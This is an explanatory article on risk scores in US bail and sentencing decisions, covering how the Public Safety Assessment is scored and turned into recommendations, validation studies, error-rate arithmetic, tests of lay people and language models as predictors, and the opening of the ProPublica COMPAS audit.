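# Risk scores and algorithmic recommendations in bail and sentencing decisions

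## How a risk score is built and reaches a judge

Criminal courts in the United States and several other countries often give judges a statistical estimate of what a defendant will do next. Court staff collect a few facts about the defendant, mostly from criminal records, and a fixed procedure turns them into a number or category. The procedure is called a *risk-assessment instrument*, and its output, a *risk score*, represents the chance of a later event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Many courts add a *recommendation*, the action that local policy advises for people with that score. The judge may follow the recommendation or choose a harsher or more lenient action, which is called an *override*.

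Judges receive risk scores at two points in a case, bail and sentencing. The calculation is much the same at both, but the legal questions differ a good deal.

### Bail and sentencing

The bail decision comes first, commonly within a day or two of the arrest. A judge or court commissioner decides whether the defendant, who is still presumed innocent, goes home until trial, and on what terms. The mildest outcome is *release on recognizance*, in which the defendant promises to return to court and pays nothing. Wisconsin courts call this a signature bond. A judge can add conditions, from a monthly phone call to an electronic ankle monitor, or can set *cash bail*, a sum that someone must deposit before the defendant leaves jail. Some states also allow judges to detain a defendant without the option of paying for release.

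Defendants given cash bail are released if they can pay, so the choice between a signature bond and cash bail does not by itself determine release, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes of Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, add that a defendant who owes no bail may still be held on other charges, for a psychiatric evaluation, or because immigration officers want to begin deportation.

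In American law, release before trial is the default. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a national project that supports courts in using the instrument described below, quotes the Supreme Court's principle that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial "the carefully limited exception". A judge may always consider whether the defendant will return to court, but APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells courts to weigh danger to the public only where state law makes it relevant. According to Montana Courts, the two concerns of that state's bail statute are public safety and the chance that the defendant won't return. Wisconsin law had the judge in Dane County consider both risks along with other factors, such as the defendant's ties to the community, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Dane County explains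 that every defendant in Wisconsin also has a right to a bail amount that would secure release. New Jersey, by contrast, nearly eliminated money bail in 2017 and lets judges detain people outright, with a presumption of detention for murder and for charges that carry life imprisonment.

At sentencing, the judge chooses a convicted defendant's punishment within limits set by the legislature. Federal law, for example, directs the judge to consider the seriousness of the offence, just punishment, deterrence, the protection of the public from further crimes by the defendant, and any training or treatment the defendant needs. Prediction bears directly on protecting the public and only loosely on the rest. Desert, in particular, depends on the crime already committed. A seventy-year-old who has killed a spouse may deserve a very long sentence while posing almost no risk, and a habitual shoplifter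 who will certainly steal again deserves a short one. The legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a compromise called limiting retributivism, in which desert sets an upper and a lower bound on the sentence and risk may move it between them. Many American sentencing reformers have taken up this approach.

Youth is one awkward case for this compromise. It raises the predicted risk of a new arrest, but most people think it also lowers blame, so it is a reason for both a longer sentence and a shorter one. This conflict hardly arises at bail, where punishment is not a proper aim and the legal question is almost entirely about predicted risk. That is partly why instruments spread faster at bail than at sentencing, and why most of the research concerns bail.

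### Scoring the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest instrument to examine because its owner publishes how every point is assigned. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now operating as Arnold Ventures, paid researchers to build it from the records of about 300 jurisdictions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) puts the number of cases at roughly 750,000, while Montana Courts give 1.5 million. The larger figure may include defendants who were never released before trial and so have no outcome that could be used to train a model.

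Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* describes how researchers narrowed 960 candidate factors in the records to nine. They combined findings from earlier studies, tested the candidates singly and then together, and kept the best predictors. When one of the nine was present, the rates of missed court appearances and new arrest rose by 5 percent or more, and the rate of new violent arrest nearly doubled. The researchers set the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor multiplies the odds of an event when the other factors stay the same. The resulting points are small whole numbers that anyone can add up. A question-and-answer sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of the developers, Christopher Lowenkamp, as saying that the points come from those multipliers, called odds ratios, in a form meant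 to make scoring easier.

The instrument does not use the defendant's race, gender, income, education, address, housing, employment, mental health or drug use. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) also excludes juvenile records and anything the defendant says in an interview.

Lee, an invented defendant, is 21. Police arrest him for stealing an electric bicycle and book him into jail. He was already awaiting trial at home on a vandalism charge, and four months ago he missed a hearing in that case and the judge issued a warrant. At 19 he pleaded guilty to shoplifting, a misdemeanour that could have brought jail time, and paid a fine. The table gives the points from the official sheet, APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). These points are still current. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, lists the same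 ones.

| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for new arrest | Points for new violent arrest | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – | 21 |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, and 1 more if 20 or younger | No |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind | Yes |
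| Prior felony conviction | As above, counted once | 1 | As above, counted once | No |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | None |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – | Once |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – | No |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – | No |
| **Lee's total** | **4 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** | |

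Each total is then converted by its own rule. For *failure to appear*, the official name for missing a required court date, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1 point becomes 2, 2 points become 3, 3 or 4 points become 4, 5 or 6 points become 5, and 7 points become 6. Lee has 4 points and so scores 4. For new arrest, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1 or 2 points become 2, 3 or 4 become 3, 5 or 6 become 4, 7 or 8 become 5, and 9 to 13 become 6. Lee has 7 points and so scores 5. The violent-arrest total produces only a yes or no, called the "violence flag", and a defendant is flagged at 4 or more points. Lee has 2 and is not flagged. Lovins and Magnuson explain that some scores cover several totals because the developers merged totals whose outcomes they could not tell apart.

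A pending charge, which no court has yet decided, adds 3 points on the arrest scale, more than any other item. A person can also receive a violence flag without any conviction. A 20-year-old charged with assault while another case is open gets 2 points for the assault charge, 1 for age and 1 for the open case, which is enough for the flag. The score uses the person's age on the day of the arrest, whatever the date of the alleged offence. The scoring manual gives the example of a person first arrested at 22 who misses a court hearing and is jailed again on the warrant at 23. On the arrest scale, the missed hearing adds one point and turning 23 removes two.

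The definitions matter as much as the points. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear if the court responds to it, for instance by issuing a warrant, even if the case is later dismissed. It does not count if the defendant missed the hearing because he was in another jail. A new arrest includes a citation or summons, even if police never took the person to the station. Because this outcome records what police do, a defendant who steals undetected is recorded as a success, and an innocent one arrested by mistake is recorded as a failure.

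Lovins and Magnuson stress that a score of 5 describes the failure rate among earlier defendants with similar records, not Lee's own probability of failure. The rate behind each score also varies from place to place. In the jurisdictions that supplied the development and validation data, roughly 90 percent of defendants who scored 1 succeeded, but APPR's guide to the matrix warns that a court adopting the PSA will not know its own rates until it has used the instrument for a while and tallied the outcomes.

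### From score to recommendation

A second document translates Lee's scores into a recommended action for the judge. Courts call it a decision-making framework or a release conditions matrix. Its main part is a grid with the failure-to-appear score along one side, the new-arrest score along the other, and an action in each box. The scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but the grid is set locally. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes how judges, prosecutors, public defenders and other local officials fill it in, guided by their statutes, their budgets and their views of how much risk is acceptable.

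*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the simple grid that Dane County used at the time of a randomised trial there. It recommended release on a signature bond if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise. A violence flag, an extradition or one of several serious violent charges led directly to cash bail. Lee has a 4 and a 5, so the recommendation was cash bail. Had the police caught him two years later, at 23, with the same record and the same recent missed hearing, his new-arrest points would have dropped from 7 to 5 and his score from 5 to 4, and the recommendation would have been a signature bond. The county has since changed its framework.

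In any New Jersey county, Lee's recommendation would come from the twelve steps in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). The grid is the ninth step. The earlier steps identify people who get a "no release" recommendation on other grounds, such as a murder charge, a score of 6 on either scale, or a violence flag together with a violent current charge. None of those grounds applies to Lee. The grid puts a 4 and a 5 at pretrial monitoring level 3, which means a phone call every other week, a meeting in person every other week, and no money bail. Lee stays at that level after the remaining steps, because two of them raise it only for certain violent or weapons charges and the last lowers it only for people whom a judge cannot legally detain.

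So for the same man with the same scores, one county would have advised a judge to ask for cash and another would advise fortnightly meetings. Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework Standard* (2018) assigns his combination of scores weekly or monthly face-to-face contact and court date reminders. In Arizona, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Decision Making Framework (DMF) Matrix (Arizona Sites)* (2015) added the two scores. Lee's total of 9 fell in the red zone, which was marked "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended".

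These disagreements are about policy, so better data on Lee would not remove them. The places could agree on exactly how often people like him miss court and still differ on how much of it to tolerate. A framework also has to deal with what the score leaves out. A man with no record who is charged with murder scores very low on the PSA. APPR accepts in its guide that many jurisdictions will write exceptions for serious charges, but warns that too many exceptions would overwhelm the rule. APPR's own model grid is narrower than several in use. It has no box for detention, because APPR holds that the grid applies only after a judge has decided to release the defendant, and the example tables of conditions leave out money that a defendant must pay up front. By contrast, New Jersey's framework can recommend detention, and Dane County's recommended cash bail.

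This added layer turns a predictor into a recommender. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, while the judge wants to know what difference bail would make. They sort defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would be arrested either way, those whose arrest bail would prevent, and those whose arrest bail would cause. A high score does not distinguish defendants whose arrest bail would prevent from those who would be arrested either way, so a grid gives both the same recommendation.

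The objection matters in practice because the remedies differ so much in how well they work. APPR's guide reports that court date reminders improve appearance rates by about 30 to 50 percent, that findings on pretrial supervision are mixed, and that no sound study shows that requiring money up front improves either appearance or safety. APPR promotes pretrial reform and is not neutral on money bail. But if its reading of the research is roughly right, a text message may do more to reduce the risk behind Lee's score of 4 for missed court than the cash bail that Dane County's grid recommended.

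### What the judge sees, and how much it binds

Staff compile the PSA from databases. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids them to calculate the scores by hand, to avoid errors. A free program, APPR's *PSA Scoring App*, calculates them and prints a report that includes the local grid. Under the same requirements, each report must show the nine answers and the three scores, and no one may merge the scores into one. In the Utah courts that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge received the scores, the answers, the past events behind each answer, and the recommendation. There was no hearing at this stage, and the judge worked alone from a file with the charges, a paragraph or two of sworn statement from the arresting officer, and the results of any criminal-history search the judge chose to run.

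Some places withhold part of this information from judges. Multnomah County computes the violence flag but leaves it off the report because local officials feared it would misinform judges. The scores there serve only as a guide to how closely to supervise someone whom the judge has already decided to release on conditions, and judges do not use them to decide on detention.

Systems can be ranked by how strongly the score influences the decision. At one end, the judge has no score and relies on the file and the lawyers. Next, the judge sees only a score and must work out what a 5, for example, calls for. In other systems, including most that use the PSA, the score comes with a recommendation. In Dane County the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and Yacoby and colleagues make the general claim that the decision always remains with the judge. Evidence on how often judges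 use that freedom is mixed.

New Jersey's statute requires pretrial staff to carry out a risk assessment in order to make recommendations (New Jersey, 2022). In some firearms cases, a recommendation of "no release" may count as prima facie evidence against the presumption that the defendant should go free, meaning that it suffices unless the defence rebuts it (New Jersey Courts, 2022). For a list of gun charges, however, the framework issues that recommendation automatically, whatever the defendant's risk scores.

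American courts have mostly avoided binding rules under which the score alone determines the outcome, and where similar rules exist, they tend to be lenient. Kentucky, for example, has let pretrial officers release people charged with minor non-violent offenses before a judge reviews the case, if their scores are low or moderate.

### Other designs, and how far they have spread

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) differs from the PSA in almost every respect. It is a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant. Staff fill in its full questionnaire of well over a hundred items from records and an interview, and the items cover family, friends, housing and attitudes as well. Its scores, from 1 to 10, rank the defendant against a reference population. A 10 means the defendant is in the riskiest tenth of that population, but it doesn't correspond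 to a fixed rate of arrest. The company does not publish the formula, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation done above for Lee. Courts have used COMPAS in bail decisions and in the reports that judges read before sentencing. In 2016, a journalists' audit of its errors by race made it the most argued-over instrument in the field.

Virginia's sentencing worksheet is more like the PSA. The state's sentencing commission publishes it as a one-page points sheet, and staff complete it for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the total is below the cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative such as probation or treatment, which the judge may decline. The aim was to find people the state could safely keep out of prison, and a high total does not increase the sentence the guidelines recommend. Early versions gave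 points for being male, unmarried or out of work. The PSA leaves out these facts, and they fit badly with the idea of punishing people for what they did.

Multnomah County used a modified version of the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) until 2023. Staff had to ask each person in custody three questions, and the interviews took so much time that many defendants came before a judge with no score. The county therefore switched to the PSA, which needs only records, and could then score everyone booked into its jail. Not needing interviews helps explain why the PSA has done so well. Between June 2023 and December 2025, the county completed 34,920 PSA assessments.

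Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions across the country give the PSA to judges. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many individual counties and cities. Severson and colleagues report that the PSA had reached 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts by December 2025. *Where are PRAI being used*, an older survey that covered more tools, found around 2019 that 11 entire states and 178 counties in other states used the PSA, the VPRAI, COMPAS or an Ohio instrument for pretrial decisions.

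### Counting the errors

All of these instruments make mistakes, and much of the disagreement about them comes from dividing the same number of mistakes by different totals. In an example with invented numbers, a court releases 100 defendants and follows them until their cases end. A defendant is *flagged* if the score was at or above some cut-off for higher risk. The PSA's violence flag is one such cut-off, and a researcher can set another at any point on the 1 to 6 scales.

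| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here 25 percent. This is realistic, since APPR's *PSA Research* gives 24 percent for new arrests in Fulton County, Georgia.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged, which is 15 of 75, or 20 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged, which is 10 of 25, or 40 percent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, which is 15 of 30, or 50 percent.

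An official defending this instrument could truthfully say that four out of five defendants who were not arrested again were not flagged. A defence lawyer could truthfully reply that half of the flags are wrong. Both claims concern the same 15 wrongly flagged people, but the official divides them by everyone who was not arrested again, and the lawyer by everyone flagged. Which division matters more depends on whether one is considering public policy or an individual client. Raising the cut-off flags fewer people who would not be arrested again, but also misses more who would, so an error rate always depends on both the score and the cut-off.

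A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that the 30 flagged defendants are 20 men and 10 women. If police arrest 10 of the men and 5 of the women, a flagged defendant of either sex has a 50% chance of arrest. If they arrest 13 of the men and 2 of the women, the total is still 15 and the table stays the same, but the rates are now 65% for men and 20% for women, so a judge who treats the flag alike for both sexes will be too hard on the women. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If men and women had the same base rate, an instrument that gave all 100 defendants the same score would be calibrated, but it would not distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

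The invented table is also more complete than real court data, because all 100 defendants were released and each has an outcome. In Fulton County, 13,965 people over two years stayed in jail for the entire pretrial period. Nobody knows how many of them would have missed court or been arrested again if released, and they probably differ from the people judges released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

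## Validation studies of how well the scores predict

To test whether a score predicts outcomes, researchers running a validation study look up the scores of people whom a court has already released, then check the records to see who missed a hearing and whom the police arrested again. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, argue that every place should run its own validation study, even for an instrument that has worked elsewhere, because record-keeping, local law and pretrial services all affect the result. Researchers can do this before a court adopts the instrument. In Pierce County, Washington, according to APPR, they retrospectively calculated PSA scores for everyone booked into the jail in 2017 and 2018.

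Most studies report the outcome rate at each score, which should worsen steadily as scores rise, and an AUC, which summarizes in one number how well the scores rank people. In the invented table of 100 released defendants, 25 had a new arrest and 75 did not, so there are 1,875 possible pairs of one person from each group. In 900 pairs, only the person with the new arrest had a flag, so the flag ranked the pair correctly. In 150, only the other person had a flag, so the ranking was wrong. In the remaining 825, both had a flag or neither did. Counting each of these ties as half a correct pair gives 1,312.5 out of 1,875, an AUC of 0.70.

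An AUC measures only how well scores rank people, so it doesn't show how often people with a given score fail. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found almost the same AUC for missed court in two judicial districts, 0.704 and 0.700, although 65 percent of defendants came to court in one and 79 percent in the other. A judge who moved between the districts could trust the ranking equally in both, but would have to relearn how often defendants with each score miss court.

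### The PSA and New York's Release Assessment

Severson and colleagues tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from those two districts. Zottola and colleagues tested it on 4,570 cases in Pennington County, more than half of them misdemeanours. New York City's own instrument, the Release Assessment, predicts only whether a defendant will attend every court date. Kitzmiller and Gewirtz retested it on recent cases (*Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*, 2025), and *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) reports the results.

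| Place and outcome | Cases | AUC | Success at lowest-risk score | Success at highest-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, came to court | 10,872 | 0.713 | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| New Mexico, no new arrest or charge | 10,872 | 0.678 | 92.0% | 59.6% |
| New Mexico, no new violent charge | 10,872 | 0.584 | 95.3% (no flag) | 87.3% (flag) |
| Pennington County, came to court | 4,570 | 0.55 | 67.1% | 58.6% |
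| Pennington County, no new arrest | 4,570 | 0.63 | 86.4% | 50.3% |
| New York City, attended every date | Arraignments in 2022 and 2023 | 0.796 | 96% | Under 50% |

In New Mexico, the missed-court scale distinguishes quite well between defendants who come to court and those who do not. Lee, the invented bicycle thief, scored 4 for missed court and 5 for new arrest. Both scores are fairly high, yet 63 percent of New Mexico defendants with a 4 for missed court came to court, and 66 percent of those with a 5 for new arrest had no new arrest or charge.

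The same scale barely predicted missed court dates in Pennington County, mainly because it failed for Native American defendants, who made up 63 percent of the sample. Their AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Higher scores are meant to indicate a greater risk of missing court, but only 43 percent of Native American defendants with a score of 1 came to court, compared with 60 percent of those with a 6. For white defendants, the AUC was 0.64, and attendance fell from 84 percent at a score of 1 to 53 percent at a 6. Zottola and colleagues advise the county not to use the missed-court score to set release conditions.

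This may be partly because the county's staff can record only the first failure in each case, so a person who is arrested before missing a hearing is counted as having come to court. The rule probably makes high scorers' attendance look better than it was, since the same history tends to raise both PSA scores. If staff followed the rule, the 1,700 cases with a missed date and the 1,697 with a new arrest do not overlap, and only about a quarter of defendants had neither. The study's summary gives a full success rate of about two-thirds, which is roughly the share who avoided either one of these outcomes, not the share who avoided both.

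New York's instrument has the best AUC of the three. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each risk factor, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026). If Lee had built up his record in New York, he would lose 6 points for a warrant in the past year, 3 for the open case and 1 for the shoplifting conviction. With a phone and a settled address, he would score 15, and 62 of every 100 released people in that band attended every court date. With neither, he would score 7, in a band where 42 of every 100 did.

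Those last two questions may be one reason for the better AUC. The PSA leaves out housing and phones, though courts have trouble reminding defendants without phones of their hearings. New York's developers also worked from 1.6 million of the city's own cases, while the PSA's drew on some 300 jurisdictions. However, the housing question means that a homeless defendant loses 5 points. The studies also cover different courts and people, so the gap between 0.796 and 0.713 can't be attributed to the designs alone.

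Most other AUCs for the PSA fall between 0.6 and 0.7. APPR's summaries give 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.65 for new arrests in Fulton County, and 0.67 and 0.68 in Thurston County, Washington. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* covered 22,387 cases in New Mexico's largest county. Severson and colleagues report AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 and note that the age items had almost no predictive power there. The PSA also predicted weakly in Dane County's randomised trial.

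The outcome rates in these studies are a better guide to how well the scores predict than adjectives such as "fair" and "good", which deserve some suspicion. An AUC of 0.678 is "fair" on the scale that Severson and colleagues use and "good" on the one in the Pennington County study. Yet both scales come from papers by Sarah Desmarais, who is also second author on the Pennington County study.

### Why most flags for a rare outcome are wrong

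The violence flag has some value for ranking defendants by risk. In New Mexico, 12.7 percent of defendants with the flag had a new violent charge, against 4.7 percent of those without it. But 87 percent of the flags were wrong, since about 1,212 of the 1,388 flagged defendants had no new violent charge. The flag also missed most of the people it was designed to find. About 446 of the 9,484 defendants without a flag had a new violent charge, compared with about 176 of those with one. The false positive rate is still only 12 percent because it is the 1,212 as a share of all the roughly 10,250 defendants who had no new violent charge.

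A much better instrument would face the same difficulty. Suppose it flags 70 percent of the people who will have the outcome and only 20 percent of those who will not. If *b* is the base rate, the positive predictive value is

0.7*b* / (0.7*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)).

With a base rate of 50 percent, 78 percent of the flags are correct. That falls to 54 percent with a base rate of 25 percent, and to 16 percent with a base rate of 5 percent, which is about how common new violent charges are. The instrument ranks people equally well in all three cases. For half its flags to be correct at a base rate of 5 percent, it would have to flag fewer than 4 percent of the people without the outcome while still flagging 70 percent of those with it.

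This arithmetic matters most when a flag leads to detention. Some policymakers want the law to presume that certain classes of defendant are dangerous unless the defence shows otherwise. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness* tested such rules on over 15,000 felony defendants whom New Mexico courts had released over four years. Between 71 and 90 percent of those the rules would have detained had no new charge of any kind.

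The paper calls that range a "false-positive rate", but the denominator is everyone the rule would detain, so the rate is 100 percent minus the positive predictive value. A rule can have a rate of 90 percent under the New Mexico definition and still have a low false positive rate as defined earlier.

Under any of these rules, at most 5 percent of the people detained would have had a new violent felony charge. The broadest rules, such as detaining everyone charged with a violent felony, did little better than picking released defendants at random, and would jail 20 or more people to prevent one violent felony. The PSA did somewhat better. Among people with the highest risk score and the violence flag, 7 percent had a new violent felony charge and 71 percent had no new charge, so detaining this group would jail about 14 people for each violent felony prevented. Someone could defend that tradeoff,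 but the AUC does not help in deciding whether to accept it.

### Defendants with no observed outcome

All of these figures are meant to describe people whom courts released. In Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues began with 20,326 cases and could use fewer than a quarter. The largest group they dropped was 8,320 cases that were still open. They also dropped 2,956 cases in which the judge set bail, because the data did not show who had paid, and 118 in which the judge held the defendant without bail. The remaining people had all been released on recognizance, so somebody had presumably already judged them to be fairly safe.

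According to APPR, courts in Fulton County did not detain people strictly by score. Nearly 40 percent of the detained people had a missed-court score of 1 or 2, while about 10 percent of the released people had a 5 or 6. Other factors affected who was released, perhaps the charge, the defendant's manner in court or ability to afford bail. If those factors also predict failure, released people differ from detained people with the same score, and researchers can't trust the released group's outcome rates to represent everyone with that score.

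A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort measured accuracy. A court has 100 defendants with low scores and 100 with high scores. If it released them all, police would rearrest 20 of the low scorers and 60 of the high scorers.

| Whom the judge detains | Low scorers released, and new arrests | High scorers released, and new arrests | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, with 20 arrests | 100, with 60 arrests | 0.71 |
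| The 50 most worrying high scorers | 100, with 20 arrests | 50, with 15 arrests | 0.56 |
| The 20 most worrying low scorers | 80, with 5 arrests | 100, with 60 arrests | 0.79 |

The instrument and the defendants are the same in every row. In the second row, the judge chooses well whom to jail, since 45 of the 50 people jailed would have had a new arrest. Because they are in jail, the data lack most of the evidence that high scores predict new arrests, and a useful instrument looks almost worthless. In the third row, the instrument looks better than it is because low scorers appear far safer than they are. Only 6 percent of the released low scorers have a new arrest, but a county that relied on that figure and released every low scorer would see a rate of 20 percent.

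Detention alone biases the estimate only slightly. If the judge in the second row had chosen at random which 50 high scorers to detain, about 30 of the 50 released would have had a new arrest and the AUC would be 0.70. The distortion arises when judges decide whom to detain using information that the score leaves out. Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary validation study which row a county resembles, though some estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

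Two smaller distortions affect the results for people who are released. Courts supervise high scorers more closely, and if supervision prevents some of the failures that the score predicted, the score looks less accurate. People also spend different lengths of time on release, and a longer wait for trial gives them more chances to miss a hearing. Severson and colleagues adjusted for both supervision and time on release, and each extra point on the arrest scale was still associated with 16 percent lower odds of avoiding a new arrest or charge. Zottola and colleagues had no release dates, so they could not adjust for time on release.

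Severson and colleagues meant to exclude from the New Mexico sample anyone who stayed in jail throughout the case, but they list only 83.4 percent of it as released before trial. Anyone in the sample who never left jail would count as a success because they had no opportunity to fail.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Even for released defendants, the records show arrests and charges, which are an imperfect guide to crime. The error matters more because it is not random. Suppose a court releases 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, and 40 in each group commit a crime before trial. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the second. The records then show 20 new arrests in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second.

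A score based only on neighbourhood would have an AUC of 0.60 for predicting arrest, close to the PSA's 0.61 for new arrests in Pierce County. Its AUC for predicting crime would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

No court would openly use a score based on where people live, but a criminal record carries some of the same information. If police patrolled a neighbourhood heavily in past years, more of its residents have a conviction or an open case, which raises their scores today. If police still patrol it heavily, more of those residents are arrested this year, which makes the scores look accurate in a validation study. A larger sample would not expose the problem, because it would only measure arrests more precisely.

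*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly objects to using re-arrest as an outcome and warns of feedback loops, in which predictions reinforce the bias in the data behind them. It also points out that convictions, unlike arrests, have been scrutinized by a court. The alternatives to re-arrest also have faults. For example, a return to prison does not always mean a relapse, because some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence.

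The size of the bias probably varies a lot by offence. Police find drug possession mostly where they search for it, but they usually learn of a homicide wherever it happens. Records of missed court dates depend less on the police, but they do depend on clerks, and Zottola and colleagues suspect that some courts stopped logging absences during the pandemic. Studies also define new arrests differently. Pennington County records one only when police bring the person to the jail, whereas the New Mexico study also counted new charges. In Kane County, Illinois, researchers had no statewide criminal records and so missed some new arrests, which makes their AUC hard to compare with those from other studies.

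### Lay people, simple formulas and language models

The PSA uses nine facts and small whole numbers. The best-known test of whether a more elaborate method predicts better used COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid selected 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, from records that journalists had gathered to audit racial gaps in COMPAS's errors. They recruited 400 people through an online job site and gave each person short descriptions of 50 defendants, listing age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority vote counted as the prediction.

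Just under half of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 52 percent of the time. The majority vote was right about 67 percent of the time and COMPAS about 65 percent. A formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did as well as either.

Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right. Without that feedback, people predicted much less accurately than the algorithms. They also did worse than the algorithms when both had more information. Judges get no such immediate feedback and may never learn what became of a defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, concludes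 that people sometimes predict as well as the algorithms and sometimes worse.

Lin and colleagues' reply is a good argument for using a formula, but it does not show that the formula must be complicated. Elaine Angelino and colleagues (2017) came close to COMPAS's accuracy with a short rule that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) still uses only age and number of adult prior crimes for the Broward County defendants, on the grounds that models with few variables perform well on these data.

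Language models are far more complex than any of these. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on the same 1,000 descriptions with the same question. None of the models beat the lay people or COMPAS, although on average they came within two percentage points of COMPAS with no training for the task. All three predicted new arrests too often. Attaching a photograph changed the answers of the two models that accept images, even when it was a placeholder showing nobody. Telling Llama to ignore protected characteristics such as race made it predict far fewer new arrests and lowered its accuracy.

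These are 2024 models, and their successors may well be steadier. But a stronger model would still have the same few facts, and formulas fitted directly to the outcomes do no better with them. A later test had a similar result, though it used another small model of that generation. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged which defendants in a sentencing study were most likely to reoffend. Its predictions added nothing to the background facts already in the data. The model relied mainly on past arrests and convictions, which happened not to predict reoffending in that group.

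Adding new information seems to improve predictions more than using a more sophisticated model. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) covers a low-security correctional facility where ordinary records were of little use for predicting recidivism, but AI measurements of the messages people wrote to one another predicted it well. A judge setting bail the day after an arrest does not have such messages, and many people would object to a court reading them.

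Methods with similar accuracy can still disagree about individuals. Mallari and colleagues report that the lay majority and COMPAS, which were roughly equal in accuracy, gave the same answer for only 69 percent of the Broward County defendants. For the rest, the prediction depended on which method was used. The language models agreed with the lay majority 83 to 87 percent of the time and with COMPAS much less often. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* describes similar disagreement among statistical models, many of which are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same person.

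## Audits of error rates by race and the COMPAS dispute

An instrument can have similar accuracy for two groups but make different kinds of errors, wrongly rating many people in one group as high risk and many in the other as low risk. To detect this, auditors use the same data as a validation study (risk scores and later arrests) but compare the errors by group.

In May 2016, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published the best-known audit, *Machine Bias*, which examined COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. It reported that the formula wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were unbiased. The two sides used the same counts, and both got the central arithmetic right.

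### How ProPublica did the audit

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward because it is large, used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people, and they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial.

The score data did not include outcomes, so the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. For each person's race, they used the sheriff's office's classification.

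A new arrest meant a jail booking for an offence committed within two years of the scoring. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing court did not count. The two-year period came from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which specifies it for the score.

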